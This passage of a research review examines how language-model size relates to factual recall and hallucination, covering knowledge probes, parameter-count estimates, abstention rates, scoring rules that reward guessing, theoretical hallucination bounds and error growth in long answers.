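Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among references that existed, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten dense models, the median fell by a little more than half for each tenfold increase in size. This is what we would expect if models learn frequent facts first and often-cited papers appear more often in training data. However, each model's median covers all topics, and larger models succeed more often on narrow topics, where even the leading papers may have few citations. This could explain part of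 the decline.

### How far the formula reaches

The narrowest topic in the set, preventing school dropout in rural areas, has 32 works in OpenAlex. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 on it and 0.90 on climate change, which has over 1.2 million works. If we treat the model as dense and count all 1.6 trillion of its parameters, the formula predicts 0.56 and 0.91, which is 0.13 too high on the rare topic. However, a single score is noisy because each topic has at most ten references.

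Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school-dropout topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and lowering the coefficient on size from 1.48 to 1.43, well within its standard error of 0.09, gives 48 trillion. All of these estimates are around 100 times the size of the largest dense model in the fit, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty of extending the curve that far.

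It is also somewhat unclear what $S$ measures, because a broad topic offers more possible right answers as well as more training text. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate the two. Education has almost 6 million works in OpenAlex, and a model asked for references on education can choose whichever ones it remembers best. On rural school dropout, ten good references would be nearly a third of the works the search found. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the question and counting the documents supporting its one answer.

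Scholarly references are also an unusual kind of fact, because they have a rigid format and training data may contain more of them than of most other facts. The study is in English and uses a single prompt. It is also observational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of model size from that of differences in training.

Matthew Smith, a co-author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, his co-authors ran the comparison with human judgments and left out his ratings. The service's verdicts matched those of the human raters 94.4% of the time, and in all 17 disagreements it had failed to confirm a real work. Such errors lower scores, and they could exaggerate the effect of frequency if the service misses obscure works more often than famous ones.

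### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the source of the earlier founding-year example, uses the more usual method of short-answer questions. (Its author is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not the Li who co-wrote the experiments on invented biographies.) The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, one from the fifth tier asks for the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and one from the seventh asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. All questions in the three hardest tiers concern either Wikidata entries or the work of particular computer scientists.

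A question's tier depends on which of six "landmark" models answer it correctly. Five are open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the 32-billion-parameter model gets it right and the 7.6-billion-parameter model gets it wrong. Questions that no landmark model answers correctly go into the seventh tier.

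A model's score $A$ is the average of its accuracies on the seven tiers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N,$$

with $N$ in billions. This gives about 39% for 8 billion parameters, 54% for 70 billion and 66% for 405 billion. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.910. Part of the reason it looks so much better than the 0.599 of Smith and colleagues is that each point is one model's average over all the questions. When they too averaged over topics and used size alone, their $R^2$ was 0.794.

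The straight line is compatible with an S-shaped curve for each level of obscurity. Among the 93 models, each tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by 7 percentage points on the easiest tier, where most models already score near the maximum, by 30 points on the fourth tier, and by 2 on the seventh. As models grow, accuracy climbs steeply on one tier after another, so the average across tiers rises in a roughly straight line.

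Part of this result comes from how Li selected the questions. He dropped any question that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one missed, which removed about 15% of the candidates. He reasons that such questions are usually ambiguous. Some surely are, but the rule also removes genuine cases of a smaller model recalling a fact that a larger one doesn't, which are evidence against the trend.

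The design itself contributes to the slope. After the filter, a landmark model that repeats its answers gets everything right up to its own tier and everything wrong above it. The 0.5-billion-parameter landmark would therefore score one-seventh, or 14%, and the trillion-parameter one five-sevenths, or 71%. These two sizes are 3.3 factors of ten apart, so the landmarks alone imply a slope of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted slope for all 93 models is 15.9 points.

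The slope is thus largely a product of how the tiers are spaced, but the design does not guarantee that 88 other models, from many developers, would fall close to the same line. Li checked whether the landmarks drive the fit by predicting each model from a line fitted to the others, and the $R^2$ hardly changed, at 0.907. This check tests the influence of the landmark models, but not the effect of selecting the questions. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, provides better evidence because Li did not select it. In ten open models with published scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation on SimpleQA and 99% on Li's questions. So the relationship with size is not an artefact of the filter, although the filter may make it look tidier than it is.

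### From scores to the sizes of closed models

Li's main purpose was to use this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from how many facts they recall. The first version of his paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and got about 1.5 trillion.

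Most of the difference came from the treatment of wrong answers. The first version subtracted a point for each one, so a model with 20 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 10 refusals in a tier of 100 questions would score −0.5. The paper stated that negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This mattered most for small models, which seldom decline to answer. Benjamin and Lawrence report that models below 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with this floor and −0.39 without it, while the average for those above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor had therefore flattened the fitted line, which increased the size estimated from a high score. Removing it also weakened the fit, lowering $R^2$ from 0.917 to 0.815.

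They also removed 131 questions, most of them because several people or places share the name in the question. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists had this kind of problem.

In his reply, Li wrote that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His July 2026 revision no longer penalizes wrong answers, so scores cannot fall below zero and the floor has no effect. It also leaves out 89 flawed questions and reports ranges for its estimates. His new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

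These estimates remain sensitive to small differences in accuracy and to how answers are scored. With a slope of 15.9 points per factor of ten, a five-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated size. In the revision's tests, a penalty of two points per wrong answer and no floor would put GPT-5.5 below 1 trillion parameters. Refusals also affect the estimates, since they now count the same as errors. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a difference Li attributes to the newer model refusing more often. Benjamin and Lawrence present their own estimate of 1.5 trillion as evidence of how much the method depends on the analyst's choices, rather than as a figure they defend.

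The relationship between size and score held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence found a slope of about 0.15 in every reasonable subset of the open models. They also agreed with two of Li's other findings, on mixture-of-experts models and change over time.

### Total or active parameters?

For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count in these formulas could be either total or active parameters. Li found that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores across 41 open mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explain 41%.

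The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of total parameters over active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation in scores. They prefer to measure the error in predicting a model's size from its score. On the first version's data, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, so total parameters still do better, but by a smaller margin.

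Smith and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which both have 17 billion active parameters per token but store 109 billion and 400 billion in total, respectively. Scout scored 0.21 on references and Maverick scored 0.61, though the two may also differ in training. Across 28 dense and mixture-of-experts models together, a fit of quality against total parameters had an $R^2$ of 0.712, but Smith and colleagues do not report the same fit for active parameters.

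These results agree with the small-scale experiments on invented biographies, in which storage depended much more on total than on active parameters. A fact about an obscure town can plausibly sit in weights that most tokens never use. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) takes this idea further by attaching large banks of extra parameters to a small model to hold long-tail knowledge, and training each part of the banks on only a portion of the data. Small models with these banks matched ordinary transformers that had twice as many parameters.

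It is less clear whether a parameter in an expert stores as much as one in a dense model. Li's mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of equal total size, but Smith and colleagues found that theirs fell below the curve for dense models. Few dense models have more than 100 billion parameters, so both comparisons rest on a small overlap in size between the two types.

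### Do newer models know more at the same size?

On many tests, small models now do as well as much larger ones did a few years ago. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's scores, divided by that model's actual size. On widely used benchmarks, the highest density doubled roughly every three and a half months. If factual recall improved at the same rate, a new 8-billion-parameter model would soon recall as much as an old 70-billion-parameter one.

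Li tested whether density doubles every three and a half months, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted their scores to both size and release date. Doubling a model's size raises its score by about 4.5 points, so if density doubled that often, scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test on the first version's data, with separate baselines for each developer and for each model family, and without the landmark models. The trend stayed close to zero each time.

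The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't rule out some progress. The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, the gain expected from making a model 1.8 times larger each year. A doubling every three and a half months would make that factor nearly 11. Newer open models may also store more than their scores suggest if they decline more questions that they could have answered.

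Published scores on other tests fit the distinction between factual knowledge and other abilities. For each test below, Li estimated how fast scores improve at a fixed model size.

| Test | Open models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
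| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

Scores rose fastest on the test that demands the most reasoning and hardly at all on the purely factual one. Li argues that this is because better training can compress skills into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary fact such as a founding year takes up the same number of bits however good the training is. He says his result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence object that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, and that the result shows only that open models of a fixed size did not get noticeably better at recalling facts about obscure subjects. Their reading seems right. The result also fits only loosely with a storage limit, since a model with plenty of unused capacity could learn more facts from better data without getting larger.

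### The frequency of the fact itself

The studies measure frequency by documents, page views or scholarly works. Most of these measures track how prominent the subject of a question is, but a fact about a prominent subject can still be obscure. For example, people often mention a famous bridge but seldom say when it opened. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded, and sorted the entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the least covered entities, models gave the correct name 30% of the time and the correct year 26% of the time. For the most covered, the figures were 73% and 47%.

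Recall also depends on the kind of fact. At equal Wikipedia coverage, models recalled the founding years of journals about 20 points more often than expected, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li suggests that this is because journals constantly appear next to dates in bibliographies, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article. This explanation is a conjecture, because he did not count these mentions in any training data.

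Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mentioned each question's subject, its answer, or both, and their results support the idea that recall depends on how often the two appear together. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents that mentioned the subject nor the number that mentioned the answer predicted accuracy. A model can be trained on thousands of documents about Dante without learning where he was born if few of them also mention Florence.

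## Do larger models hallucinate less?

How often a model hallucinates depends on how many facts it lacks and how often it answers anyway. A model that has not learned where Dante was born, for example, can reply "I don't know" or name a city. Larger models lack fewer facts, but they may be just as likely to answer when they lack one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 24 |
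| Abstained | 30 | 6 |
| Error rate | 30% | 24% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 43% | 26% |

As in the earlier example, the larger model has a lower error rate but a higher conditional rate. B's answers are also more likely to be right.

A simple formula connects the measures:

$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{conditional hallucination rate}.$$

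When accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly halves, so the conditional rate can double before the error rate rises. The conditional rate is also averaged over different questions for each model, 60 for A and 30 for B, and B's are probably harder.

### Open models of known size

Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis run AA-Omniscience, a test that invites models to abstain. When the test launched in November 2025, accuracy among open models rose clearly with parameter count, but the conditional hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1 405B had a conditional rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time. According to Jackson and colleagues, this low rate put it ahead of the larger Kimi K2 models on the index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

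Large open models released since then differ even more. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports conditional rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, and 96% for V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Both answer almost every question. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is between them in size, with 744 billion parameters, but its conditional rate is only 28%, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

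The same spread exists among very small models. MiniCPM-V 4.6, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored −85 on the index, so it must have given at least 85 wrong answers per 100 questions. MiniCPM5-1B, also from the developer OpenBMB, scored −1 by declining the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). By September 2026, it had the lowest conditional rate of any model on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. With that rate and a score of −1, it can have answered no more than about one question in 100 correctly.

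OpenBMB's later MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters and attempts 29% of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which gets twice as many right but scores far lower on the index because it attempts far more. The table gives counts per 100 questions. Counts that Artificial Analysis did not publish are calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Total parameters | Right | Wrong | Conditional rate | Wrong share of answers given |
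|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8 | 20 | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 16 | 69 | 82% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 37 | 60 | 96% | 62% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 25 | 21 | 28% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 43 | 53 | 94% | 55% |

MiniCPM5-2B and GLM-5.2 give almost the same number of wrong answers, although GLM-5.2 is nearly 300 times as large. GLM-5.2 gives three times as many right answers, but still fewer than V4 Flash, which has well under half as many parameters. However, GLM-5.2 attempts only 47% of the questions, so its accuracy may understate what it could recall.

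### Closed models within a family

*SimpleQA Verified* is a set of 1,000 short-answer questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected them from OpenAI's SimpleQA after removing duplicates and correcting the answer key. They published the accuracy of 13 models and the share of questions each attempted, and the other columns below are calculated from these figures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of these models, but the models in each family are presumably listed from smallest to largest.

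| Model | Right | Wrong | Conditional rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10% | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 69% | 96% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 44% | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10% | 32% | 36% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 23% | 28% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 44% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 21% | 24% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 16% | 20% | 46% |

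As the Gemini models get larger, they make fewer errors but have a higher conditional rate, like A and B in the invented example. GPT-5 gives more wrong answers than either of its smaller versions because it attempts 95% of the questions, while they attempt about 40%. Claude Opus 4 does better than Claude Sonnet 4 on every measure. A researcher who tested only one of these families could therefore conclude that larger models hallucinate less, that they hallucinate more, or that it depends on the measure.

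Accuracy rises with size in all three families, but only one of the three measures of error, the one in the last column, falls in every family. When a larger model gives an answer, it is more likely to be right. The percentages apply only to hard questions, since Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all missed. With search tools, the models scored almost perfectly.

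More recent closed models do far better but still differ in how often they abstain. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a conditional rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its higher accuracy.

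### Separating size from training

In July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash with the same architecture and 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was still 37%, but its conditional rate had fallen from 96% to 84%. Retraining therefore reduced the number of wrong answers per 100 questions from about 60 to 53, the same as for V4 Pro, which is 5.6 times as large. However, V4 Pro also gave more right answers than either version of V4 Flash.

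The new version also seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. It gave about an eighth fewer wrong answers, and its accuracy stayed the same. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost about an eighth of its right answers too, and accuracy would have dropped to around 32%. Another possible explanation is that it abstained less selectively but learned enough new facts to make up the difference.

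DeepSeek released V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro in April 2026, and neither abstains much, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Accuracy rises from 37% for Flash to 43% for Pro, while the conditional rate falls only from 96% to 94%. Had the conditional rate stayed at 96%, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced wrong answers from 60 to 54 per 100, which is nearly all of the actual reduction.

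Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in its predecessor, GLM-4.7. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026), its conditional rate is 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's because it abstains more. Training is a likelier explanation than size for most of this drop. Z.ai also changed the architecture and increased the training data from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens, and a much larger difference in size moved DeepSeek's conditional rate by only 2 points.

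A model that abstains more often can give far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini gets 24% right and 75% wrong and abstains on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong and abstains on 52%. If the two models can recall roughly the same facts, the newer one gives up about 2 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 49 wrong ones.

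Even a change of prompt can greatly affect how often models decline to answer. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version of the Google test. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, in August 2026 it began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. When a model answers everything, its conditional rate is close to 100% whatever its size, and its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy. Under such a prompt, larger models will almost always hallucinate less, because they recall more.

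Having learned more facts does not help a larger model with questions about invented concepts. It has to decline to answer or point out that the concept does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) consists of such questions, and its results suggest that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

None of these comparisons uses several sizes of one model with the same training in when to abstain, which would be a cleaner test. Still, they all suggest that parameter count affects the error rate mainly through accuracy, while training and instructions largely determine how often a model answers when it does not have the fact.

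### Two findings that larger models did worse

The idea that larger models might be less truthful goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). Their test, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you break a mirror. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful, a pattern known as inverse scaling. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

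Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models being better at imitating human writing, including the false things that people often write. The problem is the reverse of the one with rare facts, because here the training text contains the wrong answer many times. The pattern did not last, and by 2025 Haas and colleagues counted TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models had saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish the best models.

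Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported a different problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science. Larger models with more post-training gave more right answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. In the terms used here, the conditional hallucination rate went up. Many of the comparisons were between models that differed in both size and post-training, so they could not show that size alone was responsible.

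Gemini 2.5 shows the same pattern, and both DeepSeek V4 models still answered almost everything in April 2026. But Claude Opus 4, GLM-5 and the retrained V4 Flash show that developers can avoid this and make both large and small models abstain often.

### Facts seen once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a theoretical argument that some hallucination is unavoidable in calibrated models, whatever their size. It considers a model that generates factual statements by itself, like a base model writing a biography, and proves that the model's hallucination rate has a floor that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data.

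1. The facts are arbitrary, which means that no pattern in the training data reveals whether an unseen statement is true. A person's date of birth is like this, and a sum is not.
2. For every true statement there are many plausible false ones. A person has one date of birth, but a century contains more than 36,000 possible dates.
3. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. This is a classical result in statistics, the Good-Turing estimate. If 200 out of 1,000 statements about dates of birth concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern someone new.
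4. A calibrated model matches these proportions, so it gives about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data.
5. Since it cannot tell which of these unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, about 20% of what it generates will be false.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, state the bound as

$$f_{\text{gen}} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

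Here $f_{\text{gen}}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\widehat{MF}$, the monofact rate, is the share of facts seen exactly once. The number $m$ grows with the number of plausible falsehoods per truth, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For large training sets and many possible falsehoods, the last two terms are close to zero. With $\delta = 0.05$, the final term is 7.6 percentage points for 5,000 examples and 0.5 points for a million.

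The remaining term is miscalibration. The analyst sorts all possible statements into bins $B$ according to the probability that the model, $g$, gives them, and compares each bin's total with its total under the true distribution $p$:

$$\text{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_B \bigl|p(B) - g(B)\bigr|.$$

Miscalibration here concerns how often the model generates statements, so it differs from the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers. If the monofact rate were 20% and the miscalibration 15%, the lower bound on the hallucination rate would be 5%.

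The formula does not include parameter count, so a larger model with the same training data and the same miscalibration has the same floor, although it may come closer to the floor than a small model that also gets common facts wrong. A larger model could avoid false statements by memorizing its training data and generating nothing else. But it would assign no probability to the 20% of facts that are new, so its miscalibration would be at least 20% and the floor would drop to zero. The bound does not apply to a model that replies "I don't know", since that reply is not a factual statement.

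Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between the monofact rate and the hallucination rate on 20,000 real film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated some records more than others, drew 5,000 training examples, and generated 5,000 new records with a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. When they changed the monofact rate by varying how unevenly they repeated the records, the hallucination rate rose and fell with it.

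They then kept the monofact rate fixed and counted some of the training examples an extra time. This made the model less calibrated and reduced its hallucinations, even when only a small fraction of the examples were repeated. They suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training data, might do better to put some back. The link between the monofact rate and hallucination also appeared when they gave the records to large language models in a prompt.

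These experiments offer only indirect evidence about size. A bigram model picks a year based only on the genre, so it will often attach the wrong year to a film even if the right one appeared many times in its training data. These errors push its hallucination rate above the floor. Miao and Kearns also tried models that use more of the preceding items, and these generally hallucinated less with everything else held constant, though the effects of the monofact rate and miscalibration remained. This fits the idea that extra capacity removes avoidable errors without changing the floor, but increasing the number of preceding items a model uses is very different from increasing a language model's parameter count.

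### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even if a base model has to hallucinate, later training could teach it to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argues that training and evaluation reward guessing. The follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), argues that predicting text creates the initial pressure to hallucinate, and that tests that count only right answers then favour unwarranted guessing.

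The effect of scoring is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving it earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ points on average, which is better than abstaining only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. If the penalty is 1 point, as on AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if the penalty is 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Vempala recommends this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on this research. Kalai et al. also propose stating the penalty in the question, to test whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher. They want these rules added to established tests, because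 specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

Results since 2025 fit this account but do not prove it. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its overall model ranking, so guessing can lower a model's rank. On the original questions, the highest index score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 by September 2026. But the highest accuracy also rose, from 39% to 67%, so models did not improve only by guessing less.

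A hypothetical example shows what the argument implies for larger models. A small model has a 90% chance of being right on 20 questions out of 100 and a 5% chance on the other 80. A larger model has a 90% chance on 70 questions and a 5% chance on the other 30. The table shows the average results if both models follow the best strategy under each scoring rule.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional rate |
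|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, small model | 22 | 78 | 0 | 100% |
| No penalty, larger model | 64.5 | 35.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1-point penalty, small model | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2% |
| 1-point penalty, larger model | 63 | 7 | 30 | 19% |

Without a penalty, the larger model makes less than half as many errors as the small model. With a penalty, it makes more errors and has a much higher conditional rate, even though both models follow the same rule and get 90% of the questions they answer right. This is because the rule leads the larger model to answer more questions, of which it gets 45 more right and 5 more wrong. A rise in either rate with size therefore doesn't by itself show that a larger model is worse at judging when to abstain.

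## Do larger models make more errors as an answer gets longer?

Most of the tests so far ask for one fact at a time, but people often ask a model for a biography or an explanation that contains dozens. A longer answer gives any model more chances to be wrong. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten independent claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false one. The chance that each claim is false may also rise between the start of an answer and its end, a pattern called decline within an answer. This decline happens over many tokens, unlike drift across layers, in which the network's internal state moves away from the right answer while it computes a single token.

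### Snowballing or running out of facts?

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. Both models nearly always opened with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorization, although in a separate conversation it rejected 13 as a factor. When asked about their false justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern, in which a model follows an early mistake with further false claims that fit it, hallucination snowballing.

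These questions make the effect almost inevitable, because they take several steps to work out but the model answers in its first word and then justifies that answer. In most long answers, earlier claims place fewer constraints on later ones. For example, an actor's date of birth does little to limit which films he could have made.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether accuracy declines in longer ordinary biographies because early errors lead to later ones, an effect called snowballing. They used only GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed. About 94.5% of its claims were true in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. They then planted an error in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. After the planted error, 91.2% of claims were true, compared with 90.8%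 after the original opening. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether the section before it was short or long.

Accuracy did depend on how much GPT-4o had to write on one topic. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their career, 86.0% of the claims were true. When each 400-word text covered both topics, 88.3% were true. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first uses the facts it has learned best, then ones it has learned less well.

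### The decline in models of different sizes

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters write 500 biographies each. For every biography they looked for the point that best separates a mostly true beginning from a mostly false remainder, and scored it as

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share true before the point} + \text{share false after it}).$$

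The average score was 0.76 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.78 for the largest, while the overall share of true claims rose from 35% to 45%. A score of 0.78 means that the share of true claims is 56 percentage points higher before the split than after it. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the score always uses the best available split. But in more than 40% of the 70-billion-parameter model's biographies, the split separated true claims from false ones too cleanly for a random ordering to explain. If that model had always stopped at the best point, 82% of its claims would have been true, but it would have made only about 10 claims per biography instead of 44.

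A similar decline appears when the prompt fixes which facts the model must give. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters for five facts about a topic at once. The models got the first fact right 51% of the time and the fifth 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, they got the next right 24% of the time, compared with 45% when no wrong answer came just before it. This gap may reflect the difficulty of the topics rather than snowballing, because half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that has missed three facts about an obscure topic will probably miss the fourth anyway.

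### Does reliability "scale inversely"?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate faster as they get longer. The study covers six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), three Llama models (1 to 8 billion) and two OLMo models (7 and 32 billion). The models wrote answers for three tests: FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (many subjects) and WildHallucinations (subjects from real conversations with chatbots). Anthropic's Claude split each answer into claims and checked them, using web search for the first two tests and a fixed set of web pages for the third.

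Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic curve to the probability that a claim is false, given its relative position in the answer. With $p(0)$ for the start and $p(1)$ for the end, the study's measure of decline is

$$\text{relative rise} = \frac{p(1) - p(0)}{p(0)}.$$

On FActScore, the relative rise is 1.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 230% for the largest. Chakrabarti leaves out the smallest model, whose rise is not statistically significant, and reports that the decline grows up to 39-fold with size. But this measure divides by the starting rate, which falls from 97% to 14%. Multiplying out gives the false-claim rates at the end of an answer:

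| Qwen3 parameters | FActScore, start to end | Rise in points | LongFact++, start to end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% to 99% | 2 | 63% to 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 90% to 95% | 5 | 38% to 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 67% to 92% | 26 | 27% to 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 42% to 69% | 27 | 21% to 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 16% to 36% | 20 | 19% to 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 14% to 45% | 32 | 11% to 28% | 17 |

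The largest model makes far fewer false claims at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start. On FActScore, the smallest model's error rate can rise by at most 3 points because it is already 97%. On LongFact++, the rise in percentage points peaks at 4 billion parameters. In the Llama models on FActScore, it shrinks from 24 points at 1 billion parameters to 18 at 8 billion, although the relative rise grows from 35% to 174%. The two OLMo models contradict the headline finding even on relative rise, the measure Chakrabarti uses. On FActScore, the smaller model's error rate rises by 63% and the larger's by 24%, and the larger model's rise is not significant.

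Qwen3-32B ends its biographies with a higher false-claim rate than the smaller Qwen3-14B, and the same happens on WildHallucinations, at 85% against 70%. However, the margins of error are wide, at 79 points either way for Qwen3-32B's 230% figure.

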